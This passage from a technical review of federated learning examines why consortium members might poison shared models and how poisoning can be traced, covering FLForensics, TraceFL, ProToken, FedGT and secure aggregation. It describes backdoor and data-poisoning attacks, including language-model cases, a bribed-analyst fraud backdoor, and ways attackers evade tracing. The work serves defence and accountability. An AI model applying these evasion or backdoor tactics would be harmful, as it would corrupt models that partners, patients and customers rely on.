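where c_i is its expected cost per unit. Suppose poisoning raises the poisoner's cost by y and each rival's cost by x. The poisoner gains only if

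γ(K − 1)x > (2 + γ(K − 2))y

Among five firms with nearly identical products, a poisoner gains only if each rival's cost rises by more than 1.25 times as much as its own. The factor is higher when products are less similar, reaching 1.75 at γ = 0.5 and 5.75 at γ = 0.1. Competitors outside the consortium make sabotage less attractive because they benefit too. If the five members compete with five other firms and all ten sell nearly identical products, the factor doubles to 2.5.

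Poisoning that raises everyone's costs equally is never profitable in this economic model, however fierce the competition. If the poisoner keeps a clean copy of the trained model and its own costs don't rise, poisoning is profitable whenever the products compete at all. These results support MELLODDY's conclusion for a participant that has to use the poisoned model, and Dorner and colleagues' conclusion for a participant that can avoid it.

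The size of the gain depends on how customers react. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) studies firms that compete on the quality of their models, such as search engines and recommendation services. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its model's precision, the chance that a visiting customer accepts its offer.

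Suppose five firms each have a precision of 0.9 and share the market equally, so each earns a profit of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, its market share times its precision. If one firm secretly lowers the others' precision to 0.8 and market shares are proportional to precision, its profit rises to about 0.20, a gain of 10 per cent. If shares are instead proportional to the fifth power of precision, because customers are quick to leave a worse service, its profit rises to about 0.28, a gain of 55 per cent.

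Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose contracts under which each firm receives just enough data to leave the firms' relative market shares unchanged. One of these contracts also gives firms no reason to understate how much data they have. But they assume that all the data are genuine, so the contracts don't deter a firm from supplying false records.

Much of the later work on competition also concerns firms that use the shared model but contribute too little to it (free-riding), rather than firms that deliberately make it worse (sabotage). Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, found that organisations generate less synthetic training data for the shared model as competition between them increases. *Coopetition in Heterogeneous Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) models an established company that trains with a newcomer and then competes with it for users. *Free-Rider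 and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) looks for coalitions in which members avoid helping their competitors. A company that doesn't want to strengthen its rivals can more easily join a different coalition, or none, than sabotage a model it has agreed to build.

### Gains without rivalry

A participant can also gain from sending a false update without meaning to harm its partners. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy et al., 2024) shows that a participant can benefit from exaggerating its updates when participants have different data and each cares only about its own accuracy.

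In their example, four participants train a model with a single parameter x. Participant 1's error is x², which is lowest at x = 0. Participant 3's error is 3(x − 2)² + 2, which is lowest at x = 2. Honest training settles at x = 1.25. If participant 1 triples its gradient, training settles at 0.94. Its own error falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while participant 3's rises from 3.69 to 5.39. A hospital could do the same to make a shared model fit its own patients better.

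One proposed remedy for exaggerated updates charges each participant for the squared length of its update and credits it with the average squared length of the others' updates. In tests with three participants, participants gained from exaggerating their updates on FeMNIST and on predicting the next character in Shakespeare, but hardly at all on Twitter messages. Large enough payments removed the advantage.

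Payments for good results create another motive. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) note that when rewards, rankings or access rights depend on a score, participants have a reason to raise the score even if the model gets worse. They rate a set of rules by the largest gain in score one participant can get per unit of collective benefit lost. The Montreal surgeon who falsified records to enrol more patients had a similar motive.

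### Hospitals, drug companies and banks

Public hospitals that treat different regions have little to gain from one another's errors, though they may still exaggerate their updates to make the shared model suit their own patients, or falsify records for credit or money. Private hospitals can be direct competitors. Nguyen and colleagues describe three for-profit healthcare organisations that jointly develop a detector for diabetic eye disease while competing for some of the same customers. If one of them could keep a better detector for itself, it might attract patients. But poisoning the shared detector would risk the eyesight of its partners' patients, which most managers would presumably refuse to do even if it were profitable.

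Drug companies compete more openly, and the members of MELLODDY treated their data as trade secrets, but poisoning would be a slow and uncertain way to hurt a competitor. The models are used early in drug discovery, and Oldenhof and colleagues note that about 90 per cent of the candidates that reach clinical studies fail anyway. The companies' prediction tasks also overlapped little, so a poisoner would struggle to target a particular rival's project.

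The project's design gave each company some protection from its own poison. All ten companies shared the first part of the network, the trunk, while each kept a private final part, the head, for its own tasks. A company could in principle submit invented laboratory tests as extra tasks, which would distort the trunk but leave its real records intact. It could then refit its head on the real records, although it would still depend on the damaged trunk. Each company also had a model trained only on its own data to fall back on. MELLODDY was probably right that its members wouldn't want to poison the shared model, but their limited gains from a rival's errors are a better reason to believe this than the experiment with film ratings.

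It is harder to judge whether banks would gain from poisoning. Jia and colleagues use fraud detection as an example of a task where some banks might want better models than others. A bank could benefit if fraudsters moved to its competitors. But a shared fraud model is valuable because one bank may see a scheme before the others do, and a bank using a badly poisoned model would soon lose money. Sabotage is therefore unattractive to a bank without a clean copy of the model, and the benefit would be uncertain even with one.

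An employee who wants the model to miss a particular fraud pattern has different incentives. Suppose a criminal group bribes an analyst at one of five banks to label a certain kind of payment as legitimate. The analyst doesn't need a clean copy of the model and doesn't care whether the banks compete. The analyst wants the shared model to work well in every other respect, so that all five banks keep using it. If each bank would otherwise have blocked £100,000 of these payments a month, the group gains up to £500,000 a month, while the analyst's own bank bears only a fifth of the loss.

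Like other backdoors, this one is most likely to work if the pattern is rare at the other banks. The criminals might find it simpler to have the analyst approve their payments directly, but that would work at only one bank. MELLODDY's argument doesn't apply here, since the analyst doesn't mind a small loss of accuracy at the bank. Side payments wouldn't deter the analyst either, because the bank, not the analyst, would pay them.

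## Can poisoning be traced when the coordinator sees every update?

A bribed bank analyst has little to fear unless the other banks can trace a corrupted model to the analyst's bank, and the bank can trace it to the analyst. Attribution means showing which participant caused a given corruption, with evidence that others can check. It is easiest when no cryptography hides the updates, because the coordinator can then read and store each one. Even so, the partners have to establish four separate facts:

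- The participant sent this update.
- The update caused the fault in the shared model.
- Someone corrupted it on purpose.
- A particular person did so.

*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom, 2026) argues that any useful response to poisoning needs evidence that others can verify of who acted, what changed and when. It also warns that a dishonest server could change participants' weights or tamper with the aggregation. The partners therefore can't rely on the coordinator's word alone for what a hospital sent.

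### Signed updates and tamper-evident logs

Digital signatures can show which hospital sent an update. Each hospital keeps a private key, and everyone else has the matching public key. Before uploading, the hospital computes a hash of its update, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the update changes. It then signs the hash together with the round number, its sample count and the hash of the model it started from. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but the coordinator can't forge one for an altered update.

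The coordinator could still delete an update or swap the order of two rounds. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so a change to round 12 alters every later hash. The coordinator could recompute those hashes to hide the change, but if it has to send the newest hash to all participants after every round, they can see that the recomputed hashes don't match the ones they received.

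A signature proves only that someone used the hospital's key. Because the Project Admin creates the startup kits in NVIDIA FLARE, an accused hospital could argue that the Project Admin had kept a copy of its key. It could not argue this if it had generated the key itself and sent only the public half for certification, but it could still say that an intruder stole the key. A valid signature also does not show that the update is sound, since a hospital can sign a poisoned update.

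### Training again without the suspect

The most direct test of cause is leave-one-out retraining, in which the consortium retrains the model without each participant in turn and checks whether the fault disappears. Suppose the shared model of ten hospitals calls 95 per cent of marked X-rays healthy. If leaving out hospital 4 lowers that figure to 3 per cent, but leaving out any one of the other nine keeps it near 95, then hospital 4's contribution caused the backdoor.

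With ten hospitals, retraining without each one in turn takes ten more training runs. It also misses a fault with two independent sources. If hospitals 4 and 7 both planted the same backdoor, removing either one leaves the backdoor in place, so both look innocent.

The Shapley value, a contribution score from game theory, avoids this problem by testing every possible group. Let v(S) be the share of marked films that a model trained by group S misreads. The score of participant k is

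φ_k = Σ_S [|S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers all groups S that do not include k. This is the average change that k makes when the participants join one by one in random order. If hospitals 4 and 7 can each plant the full backdoor alone, each gets a score of 0.5, because each has an even chance of joining before the other. But ten participants form 1,023 groups. At one day per training run, the calculation would take 2.8 years.

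Some substitutes need less computation, but they provide weaker evidence. *Lazy But Effective* (2025) describes the usual approximation of influence, which requires a matrix of second derivatives and a strictly convex loss. Modern models often don't meet the convexity condition, and for a model with a million parameters, the matrix would have a trillion entries. *An Exploratory Analysis on Users' Contributions in Federated Learning* (Huang, Talbi and colleagues, 2020) simulated several contribution measures with malicious participants and found a clear trade-off between speed and the ability to isolate the damage. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (Geimer, Fiz and State, 2024) found that participants' Shapley scores changed with the aggregation method, so an accused hospital could fairly object that its guilt should not depend on that choice.

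Subtracting a participant's influence from the finished model is a faster way to approximate leave-one-out retraining. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) reports doing this 49 to more than 200 times faster than retraining. At those speeds, testing all ten hospitals would take between a twentieth and a fifth of one training run. The method assumes limits on how far an attacker's contribution can stray, so it is better suited to choosing a suspect, whom the consortium can then test by retraining once without that participant.

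### Testing each site's model on the others' data

In cross-site validation, each hospital tests the other hospitals' models from the same round. With ten hospitals, this takes 90 tests and no retraining. Suppose hospital 4's model scores 70 per cent on the other hospitals' data, where their own models score about 90. If those nine models also score 90 on hospital 4's films, its data look ordinary but its update doesn't fit them, which suggests a software fault or tampering. If they score badly on its films, hospital 4 has different patients or different labels, and the labels may be wrong accidentally or deliberately.

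A dishonest hospital can misreport its own test results, but nine others also run tests. Backdoors are the bigger weakness, because a hospital without marked films can't detect that a model misreads them. Sending partners individual models also reveals more about each hospital's data than sending only the average.

Some designs reduce this exposure or the need for a trusted tester. Huang, Talbi and colleagues describe a scheme in which one participant generates artificial samples, another labels them with its own model, and the two compare labels. In *FIDELIS* (2025), every participant trains its own "judge", a program that learns what normal training looks like from 45 statistics about gradients on a public data set.

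| Method | Work for ten participants | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site validation | 90 tests | Misses backdoors whose trigger appears in nobody's data |
| Leave-one-out | 10 training runs | Misses a fault that two participants cause independently |
| Shapley value | Models for 1,023 groups | Cost, and scores that depend on the aggregation method |

### How FLForensics traces one wrong answer

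*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLForensics, a method that requires no retraining. It needs the shared model and every participant's update from selected rounds, called check points, which by default are every tenth round. For a small image model with 100 participants and 150 check points, these files took up 15 GB. With ten participants, all 1,500 rounds would fit in roughly the same space.

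Tracing begins after someone finds an input that the finished model gets wrong, such as a marked chest X-ray that shows pneumonia but is classified as healthy.

1. At each check point t, the coordinator computes the gradient of the loss for this film with the label "healthy". It multiplies the gradient by each participant's update and adds up the results:

   s_i = −Σ_t α_t × ∇ℓ(x, y; θ_t) · Δ_i,t

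Here x is the film, y the wrong label, θ_t the shared model and α_t the learning rate. A positive score means that participant i pushed the model towards the wrong answer. If the gradient for a single parameter is −2 and the learning rate is 1, a hospital that raises the parameter by 0.3 scores 0.6, and one that lowers it by 0.1 scores −0.2.
2. The coordinator repeats the calculation with the same label but a different input, which can be random noise, to get a second score, s′_i.
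3. A clustering program groups participants with similar pairs of scores. The coordinator keeps the clusters whose average s is positive.
4. For each cluster it keeps, the coordinator divides the average s′ by the average s. It accuses the members of any cluster whose ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the kept clusters combined. It judges participants outside any cluster by their own ratios.

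The second score protects honest participants whose data includes many examples of the label the model wrongly predicted. For example, a screening clinic that sees mostly healthy people pushes the model towards "healthy" on almost any film.

| Participant | Score on the marked film | Score on the other input |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | High | Low |
| Screening clinic with mostly healthy films | High | High |
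| Hospital with few healthy films | Low | Low |

Without the second score, the method wrongly accused 10 of 80 honest participants in one test on CIFAR-10. With it, the method accused none.

In step 4, the overall ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one cluster's ratio is always at or below it. If any cluster has a positive average s, FLForensics will flag at least one client as malicious, even when the wrong answer was an ordinary mistake, so the consortium has to check first that the input belongs to an attack. Jia and colleagues offer a test for this, which correctly classified 48 of 50 attack inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors.

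#### What the theorems assume

The theorems behind FLForensics assume that every client takes part at every check point, as they would in a consortium, and that the loss changes linearly over the length of one update. They define an attacker as a client whose update, at every check point, leaves the loss on the marked film no higher than an honest update would, and the loss on the other input no lower.

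If the loss changes linearly, the change equals the gradient times the update. The scores add up these products, so the attacker's s is at least as high as an honest participant's, and its s′ is no higher. The proof separately assumes that the screening clinic's s is at least as high as that of a hospital with few healthy films.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold in practice. The theorems also allow ties and don't cover the clustering, so they don't bound how often the method accuses honest participants.

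#### Results on five data sets

In the experiments, 20 per cent of participants were attackers. The experiments tested three kinds of attack, two with a trigger and one with unusual but unmarked inputs. FLForensics classified every participant correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations of attack and data set. The table gives each data set's worst result across the three attacks.

| Data set | Participants | Honest participants accused | Attackers missed |
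|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 100 | 0% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Sentiment140 (Twitter messages) | 100 | 3.8% | 0% |
| ImageNet-Fruits (fruit photographs) | 40 | 3.1% | 12.5% |

Jia and colleagues then tested attackers who tried to avoid being traced, using CIFAR-10.

| Attacker's behaviour | Backdoor success | Attackers missed | Honest participants accused |
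|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in every round | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks every fifth round | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks every tenth round | 12% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Attacks in half the rounds, at random | 55% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Attacks in a fifth of the rounds, at random | 20% | 35% | 1.3% |
| Puts the trigger in random places | 10% | 30% | 0% |

"Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning" concludes that an attacker can evade FLForensics only by making the attack weak. This is mostly fair, but a 20 per cent success rate might be enough for a fraudster who can retry a payment many times. The paper's tests also leave out an attacker who knows which rounds are check points and behaves honestly in them. A small consortium can close that gap by storing the updates from every round.

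FLForensics also worked against an attack that altered images but left their labels correct. It identified every attacker but wrongly flagged 6 per cent of honest participants. It did not work against untargeted poisoning, because that causes errors across many inputs and leaves no particular one to trace.

#### Fitting the method to ten participants

The clustering program in FLForensics required at least seven members per cluster, so a single attacker among ten can't form one. Even in the test with 40 participants, Jia and colleagues had to enter every score twice. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) tested FLForensics on ten participants training a language model together, three of whom had used documents containing a hidden watermark. The original version flagged none of the ten. A version with a different clustering program flagged 33 to 100 per cent of the three and wrongly flagged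 19 to 24 per cent of the others.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FLForensics, which is meant to find attackers, because all ten participants had followed the training procedure. But it suggests that a small consortium should drop the clustering. The coordinator can plot ten pairs of scores on one chart and retrain without whichever participant stands out. When Jia and colleagues retrained without the accused participants in one of their own tests, the attack's success rate fell from 17.4 to 5.6 per cent.

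### Newer methods

*TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) also works backwards from a single answer, and tests whether this can find faulty data in groups of ten. The method relies on averaging being linear. Each neuron in the shared model multiplies its inputs by averaged weights, so its result, before any further processing, is the weighted sum of what the participants' own neurons would have given for the same inputs. For each participant, TraceFL multiplies their share of each neuron's result by that neuron's effect on the final answer, then adds up that participant's results across the model.

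In each test, one participant's data had a wrong label, such as "fat tissue" in place of "tissue around a tumour". TraceFL identified that participant in every test on images and in 94 to 100 per cent of those on text. However, when the model's answer is correct, TraceFL is designed to pick out the participant with the most relevant training data. A hospital that supplied most of the pneumonia films might therefore rank high for a pneumonia error that it didn't cause.

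*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models, which produce an answer one word or word fragment at a time. It adds up each participant's share over the whole answer. On medical, financial, mathematical and programming tasks, the method identified the responsible participant 98.6 per cent of the time on average, and more than 92 per cent of the time with 55 participants.

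Any method for tracing poisoning has to examine what a participant changed, because after a few rounds with a backdoor, every hospital starts from an infected model and returns one. When Zhang and colleagues tested visible updates directly for the watermark, they wrongly flagged at least 57 per cent of innocent participants, because the shared model already contained it. They instead score the model with and without the participant's update and take the difference, a method they also designed to work on hidden updates.

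Other recent methods look for suspicious updates during training. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) checks each update for 28 structural features and combines updates more defensively in suspicious rounds. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the coordinator of a ten-member group used FLTrust, the rule that judges updates against trusted data. Trust scores averaged 0.38 to 0.43 for honest members and 0.16 to 0.29 for malicious ones. The difference was consistent, but every member always scored above zero, so the rule never excluded anyone outright. Most of the malicious members' data were clean, which made their updates partly useful.

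Nearly all this evidence comes from simulations with public data. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (November 2026) still uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A test on the stored updates of a real consortium would be much more persuasive.

### Accident or intent

An update depends only on the starting model, the data, the training code and some random choices. If one hospital swaps two diagnostic codes by mistake and another does so on purpose with the same films, they send identical updates, so no analysis of the updates can show which hospital did it on purpose.

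A miscalibrated scanner can corrupt images in the same way as deliberately added noise. A hospital can also plant a backdoor by accident. If its screening machine prints a small mark on every film and nearly everyone it screens is healthy, the model may learn that the mark means "healthy". FLForensics could correctly trace the fault to this hospital but would label the hospital malicious. Gill and colleagues more carefully list faulty sensors, labelling mistakes and misdiagnosis among the possible causes of the errors that TraceFL traces.

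Hospitals with unusual patients are particularly at risk of being falsely accused. *Coward* (2025) found that some honest participants with large, lopsided data sets sent extreme updates, while the attacker's updates were slightly smaller than most and looked unremarkable. The detection rule in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) flags large deviations from the group's average in either direction. *GShield* (2025) uses one detector for both malicious and low-quality updates, so investigators can't infer intent from its alarms.

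#### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1 site in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95 per cent of malicious sites but flags 5 per cent of honest ones. Among 100,000 sites, it would flag 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones. The probability that a flagged site is malicious is therefore 95/5,090, or about 1.9 per cent.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. The table shows the effect of that rate here, still assuming that the detector catches 95 per cent of malicious sites. The last row uses 60 incidents per 1,000 members a year, the highest rate that seemed compatible with the lack of reported cases.

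| Malicious sites | Flags 5% of honest sites | Flags 1% | Flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 6 in 100 | 55% | 86% | 98% |

Some detectors wrongly flag far more than 5 per cent of honest participants. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) tested several on five image data sets with no attack. FLAME, a well-known method, flagged 35 to 44 per cent of honest participants, and FLDetector flagged 32 to 48 per cent. The paper's own best method flagged at most 2 per cent. These tests used 100 to 400 participants, and a group of ten gives a detector much less information about what normal updates look like.

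Even if a test wrongly flags each honest member only 5 per cent of the time, a consortium of ten honest members has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Repeating the test in the next round doesn't help much, because a children's hospital will still have unusual patients. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. A consortium can leave a flagged update out of one round without accusing anyone. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* takes this approach, partly to avoid permanently expelling honest participants.

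#### Evidence from inside the site

Evidence that doesn't depend on the updates can quickly raise the probability that a site is malicious. Before the alarm, the odds that a site is malicious are 1 to 999. The alarm multiplies them by 19, because it is 19 times as likely at a malicious site as at an honest one. Suppose an auditor then finds labels that contradict the patients' charts, and that among sites that trigger an alarm, this happens at 80 per cent of malicious ones and 4 per cent of honest ones. The finding multiplies the odds by a further 20 and raises the probability to 28 per cent.

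Suppose the staff logs also show that someone changed these labels in bulk without a work order, which is 25 times as likely at a malicious site as at an honest one. The probability that the site is malicious is then 90 per cent. The figures are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, but they illustrate why an investigation is much more useful than a second detector.

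Rerunning the training on preserved data is especially useful when updates are signed. For each round, the hospital keeps a copy of its data, code, starting model and random settings, and signs a hash of the data along with its update. An auditor can then repeat the training. Small differences are normal because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so the consortium should agree on a tolerance beforehand. If the result differs from the signed update by more than that, someone altered the update or ran different code.

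If the rerun reproduces the update, the update came from those data, and the auditor can compare the labels with the original charts. A poisoner who keeps the false labels risks being exposed by this comparison, but if they substitute correct ones, the rerun won't reproduce the update. The comparison won't help if the charts are also false, or if the labels are a radiologist's opinion of difficult films. In the latter case, other radiologists would have to reread the films without knowing the original labels.

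None of these checks proves intent. A contradiction between charts and labels could come from a faulty export program, and a failed rerun could come from an old version of the code. When a fault occurs and which records it affects can help show whether it was accidental. A fault looks like an accident if it begins on the day of a software update and affects every record, but not if it affects only payments from a single group of accounts and stops during an audit. The strongest evidence may be a message or document, such as the traders' requests in the LIBOR case or the reports labelled "true" and "false" in Montreal.

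### From the site to a person

To work out who could have made the change and who did, the site needs records of who edited labels, installed code or privacy filters, started training and used the signing key. Shared accounts make these records nearly useless. Even a personal account identifies only the login, since an intruder may have stolen the Org Admin's password. Investigators would want to match the login with other evidence, such as door records, work schedules or the computer it came from.

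*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* likewise treats attribution as a judgement that draws on many kinds of information and is always somewhat uncertain. ByteDance could search its own login records, but a consortium depends on logs kept by the hospital under suspicion, and the Org Admin may be able to edit them. If the hospital sent a hash of each day's logs to an outside party, any later changes could be detected without revealing to the partners who works there or what they do.

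## Can updates stay secret while their senders stay accountable?

The tracing methods described so far require the coordinator to read every member's updates. Many members will not allow this, because an update reveals information about the records used to compute it. In MELLODDY's risk analysis, Oldenhof and colleagues describe an attack that uses one drug company's update to infer, with more than 90 per cent accuracy, whether a particular compound was in that company's data. A rival could use this attack to learn what the company is working on, so MELLODDY hid the updates even from its own coordinator.

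Hospitals have similar reasons for secrecy. According to *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), attackers can reconstruct training images pixel for pixel from a single participant's update, but such attacks become much weaker against the combined update as more participants contribute. In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), an attacker trying to tell whether a person's data were used scored 0.906 against individual sites' results and 0.609 against the combined result, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always being able to tell. Without protection, the attacker's score rose as sites got smaller, from 0.61 at 130 donors per site to 0.98 at 20.

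### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation lets a coordinator add up updates that it cannot read. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to combine updates of 3, 5 and −2 to a single parameter. Each pair first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 40 for A and B, 17 for A and C, and 60 for B and C. One member of the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so results wrap round at 100 and −79 becomes 21.

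| Hospital | True update | Masks | Message to the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +40 + 17 | 60 |
| B | 5 | −40 + 60 | 25 |
| C | −2 | −17 − 60 | 21 |

The messages add up to 106, or 6 modulo 100, which is the sum of the true updates. A single message reveals nothing about its sender's update. The coordinator receives 60 from A, but an update of 50 with masks adding up to 10 would also produce 60.

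If C's connection fails after A and B have sent their messages, the coordinator gets 85 instead of 8, because the masks that A and B share with C are still in the sum. The usual protocol prevents this with secret sharing. Each participant splits its keys among the others beforehand, so that enough of them can reconstruct the missing masks. MELLODDY switched secret sharing off because it needed all ten companies to stay connected anyway.

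MELLODDY also added a mask that all the companies knew but the coordinator did not. If A, B and C each add a common mask of 30, the coordinator's total becomes 96, and the hospitals subtract 90 to recover the 6. MELLODDY's coordinator therefore combined the updates without learning even their sum. The masking took a lot of computation because each company had to generate random numbers for every value it sent in every round. To reduce it, all the companies sent values for the same random selection of parameters.

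The companies still received the combined update, which leaks information. Oldenhof and colleagues accept that a company could find out that somebody had trained on a certain compound, but it could not tell who as long as all ten companies took part in every round. If one company left, the others could test the model before and after, and attribute any compound they could no longer detect to the company that had left. The suggested remedy is a legal rule that members may join or leave only in groups.

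Summing updates also hides each one less well than the small example suggests. *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* studies whether a dishonest server can tell which of two possible updates a client submitted. The other clients' updates easily hide the difference when there is only one parameter, but with a million parameters the server can subtract each candidate from the sum and see which remainder looks more like a sum of ordinary updates. Even a finished model reveals something about its training data. *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (2025) found significant leaks from every type of model it tested, especially about molecules in the rarer classes, which are often the most valuable.

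Noise can reduce these leaks. In *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024), the masks add up to a small random amount instead of zero. With masks of 40, 17 and −56, the three hospitals' total would be 7 instead of 6. MELLODDY rejected noise because it made the models too inaccurate.

### The same masks hide a poisoner

Suppose the three hospitals expected a total of about 12 and got 6. C may have sent −2 when an honest update would have been 4, but A or B could equally well have caused the shortfall. The coordinator can see that the combined update is poor but can't tell which hospital is responsible.

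Masking also removes several protections against poisoning. The coordinator can't use the median, Krum or FLForensics, and it can't apply the participants' weights. If it doubled A's message, it would also double A's masks, which would then no longer cancel. Each participant therefore has to multiply its own update by its weight before masking it, and nobody else can check that it used the agreed weight. An update a thousand times too large would also reach the sum unnoticed, although the damage to the model would soon be obvious.

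Retraining without a suspected member conflicts with secrecy for the same reason that a company's departure does. Comparing the models trained with and without that member would help to show who planted a backdoor, but it could also show which compounds the member contributed. Expelling a suspect halfway through training would allow a similar comparison between the models from before and after the expulsion.

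### Testing overlapping groups

The coordinator can learn more by summing updates in small groups instead of all at once. Suppose seven hospitals form three overlapping groups of four, and secure aggregation gives the coordinator only each group's sum.

| Group | Hospitals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

No two of the seven hospitals belong to the same combination of groups, so three tests are enough to find one culprit. For example, if groups 1 and 3 produce bad models and group 2 produces a good one, the culprit is hospital 5, the only hospital in groups 1 and 3 but not in group 2.

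The scheme works only if there is a single culprit. If hospitals 1 and 4 are both malicious, groups 1 and 3 again look bad, and the coordinator wrongly accuses hospital 5. A single wrong test result can also lead to a false accusation. If hospital 5 is the culprit but group 3 passes by mistake, the coordinator accuses hospital 1.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses more groups to make such mistakes less likely. In the main experiments, 15 participants formed eight overlapping groups of four. The coordinator tested each group's model on 100 examples of its own, sorted the groups into clusters and treated the best-performing cluster as clean. A decoding program based on error-correcting codes then estimated how likely each participant was to be malicious, and the likely culprits were excluded. The coordinator did this only once, in the first or fifth round.

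The attackers relabelled handwritten 1s as 7s in MNIST, horses as deer in CIFAR-10, and melanomas as harmless moles in ISIC2019, a collection of skin images. The table shows the percentage of images in each attacked class that the finished model misclassified as the attackers intended.

| Attackers among 15 | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, FedGT | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, FedGT | ISIC2019, no defence | ISIC2019, FedGT |
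|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 25.9 | 15.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 25.4 | 17.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 17.6 | 4.9 | 30.5 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 38.4 | 5.3 | 38.7 | 17.7 |

One attacker among 15 participants did little damage even without a defence. Three attackers, a fifth of the participants, did much more, and FedGT removed most of their effect on CIFAR-10. Results were mixed on the skin images, which are a better guide to a real consortium because the participants' data differed. About a fifth of the group test results were wrong. FedGT reduced the number of misread melanomas even when nobody was attacking, apparently by excluding honest participants with unusual data. With three attackers, its average accuracy across all classes was 58.5 per cent, compared with 61.9 per cent with no defence. A second version, which excludes only as many participants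 as it estimates to be malicious, reached 62.9 per cent.

These experiments cover only data poisoning. A participant that alters its own updates could send an honest one to the test groups and a poisoned one in the next round. A backdoor would also pass the tests unless some of the coordinator's 100 examples contained the trigger.

#### How much privacy the groups give up

Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that their 15-participant setup of FedGT gives each participant as much privacy as secure aggregation among four. The coordinator can add and subtract the group sums in any combination, but at least four updates remain mixed. The same is true for the seven hospitals. For instance, subtracting group 2's sum from group 1's leaves the updates of hospitals 1 and 5 minus those of hospitals 2 and 6.

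But this guarantee covers only the group sums. If the coordinator excludes hospital 5 and then asks for the sum of the other six updates from the same round, it can subtract group 2's sum to get the sum of the updates from hospitals 1 and 4. Running the round again without hospital 5 helps only if the new updates differ enough from the old ones.

A consortium of five hospitals would lose most of its secrecy by using the method. Any two groups of four have three members in common, so subtracting one group's summed updates from the other's leaves the difference between two hospitals' updates. For larger groups, the method adds a modest amount of communication. The test round needed about twice as much as ordinary secure aggregation among all 15 participants, and the other rounds needed no extra.

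#### Scoring members over many rounds

*Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020) found that a server can rank participants by data quality without any special groups, if a different random selection takes part in each round. Everyone in a round gains a point if the model improved more than in the previous round. They lose a point if it improved less than in the following round, and another if it got worse. After 100 rounds, participants with many false labels tend to have low scores. The ranking was better than chance in every setting, including one with two of five participants per round, but it became less accurate as the number of participants grew.

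When every consortium member takes part in every round, all members get the same score. Pejó and colleagues regard the ranking as a privacy leak and recommend full participation as the simplest way to stop it. MELLODDY's rule that all companies must stay connected therefore protected honest companies with poor data, but would also have protected a poisoner.

Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), in *Detect & Score*, avoid this by applying the scoring rules to FedGT's groups and repeating the tests in every round. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 if the method accuses every attacker and nobody else. With one attacker among 15 and uneven data, a single round of FedGT scored 0.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 on the skin images. Repeating FedGT in all 20 rounds raised the scores to 0.42 and 0.90, and the combined method scored 0.72 and 0.88.

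Repeated testing weakens privacy, however. Late in training, a hospital's model hardly changes between rounds, so the coordinator can combine group sums from different rounds almost as if they came from the same round. Choosing groups that prevent this is still an open problem.

*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) avoids small groups. Under full secure aggregation, everyone can test the old model and the new one. Each member can also test two more: the old model plus its own update, and the new model minus that update. A member could use these to calculate its own contribution, but it would have a reason to lie. The "Everybody-Else" score therefore measures a member's contribution using only its partners' reports about their own two models.

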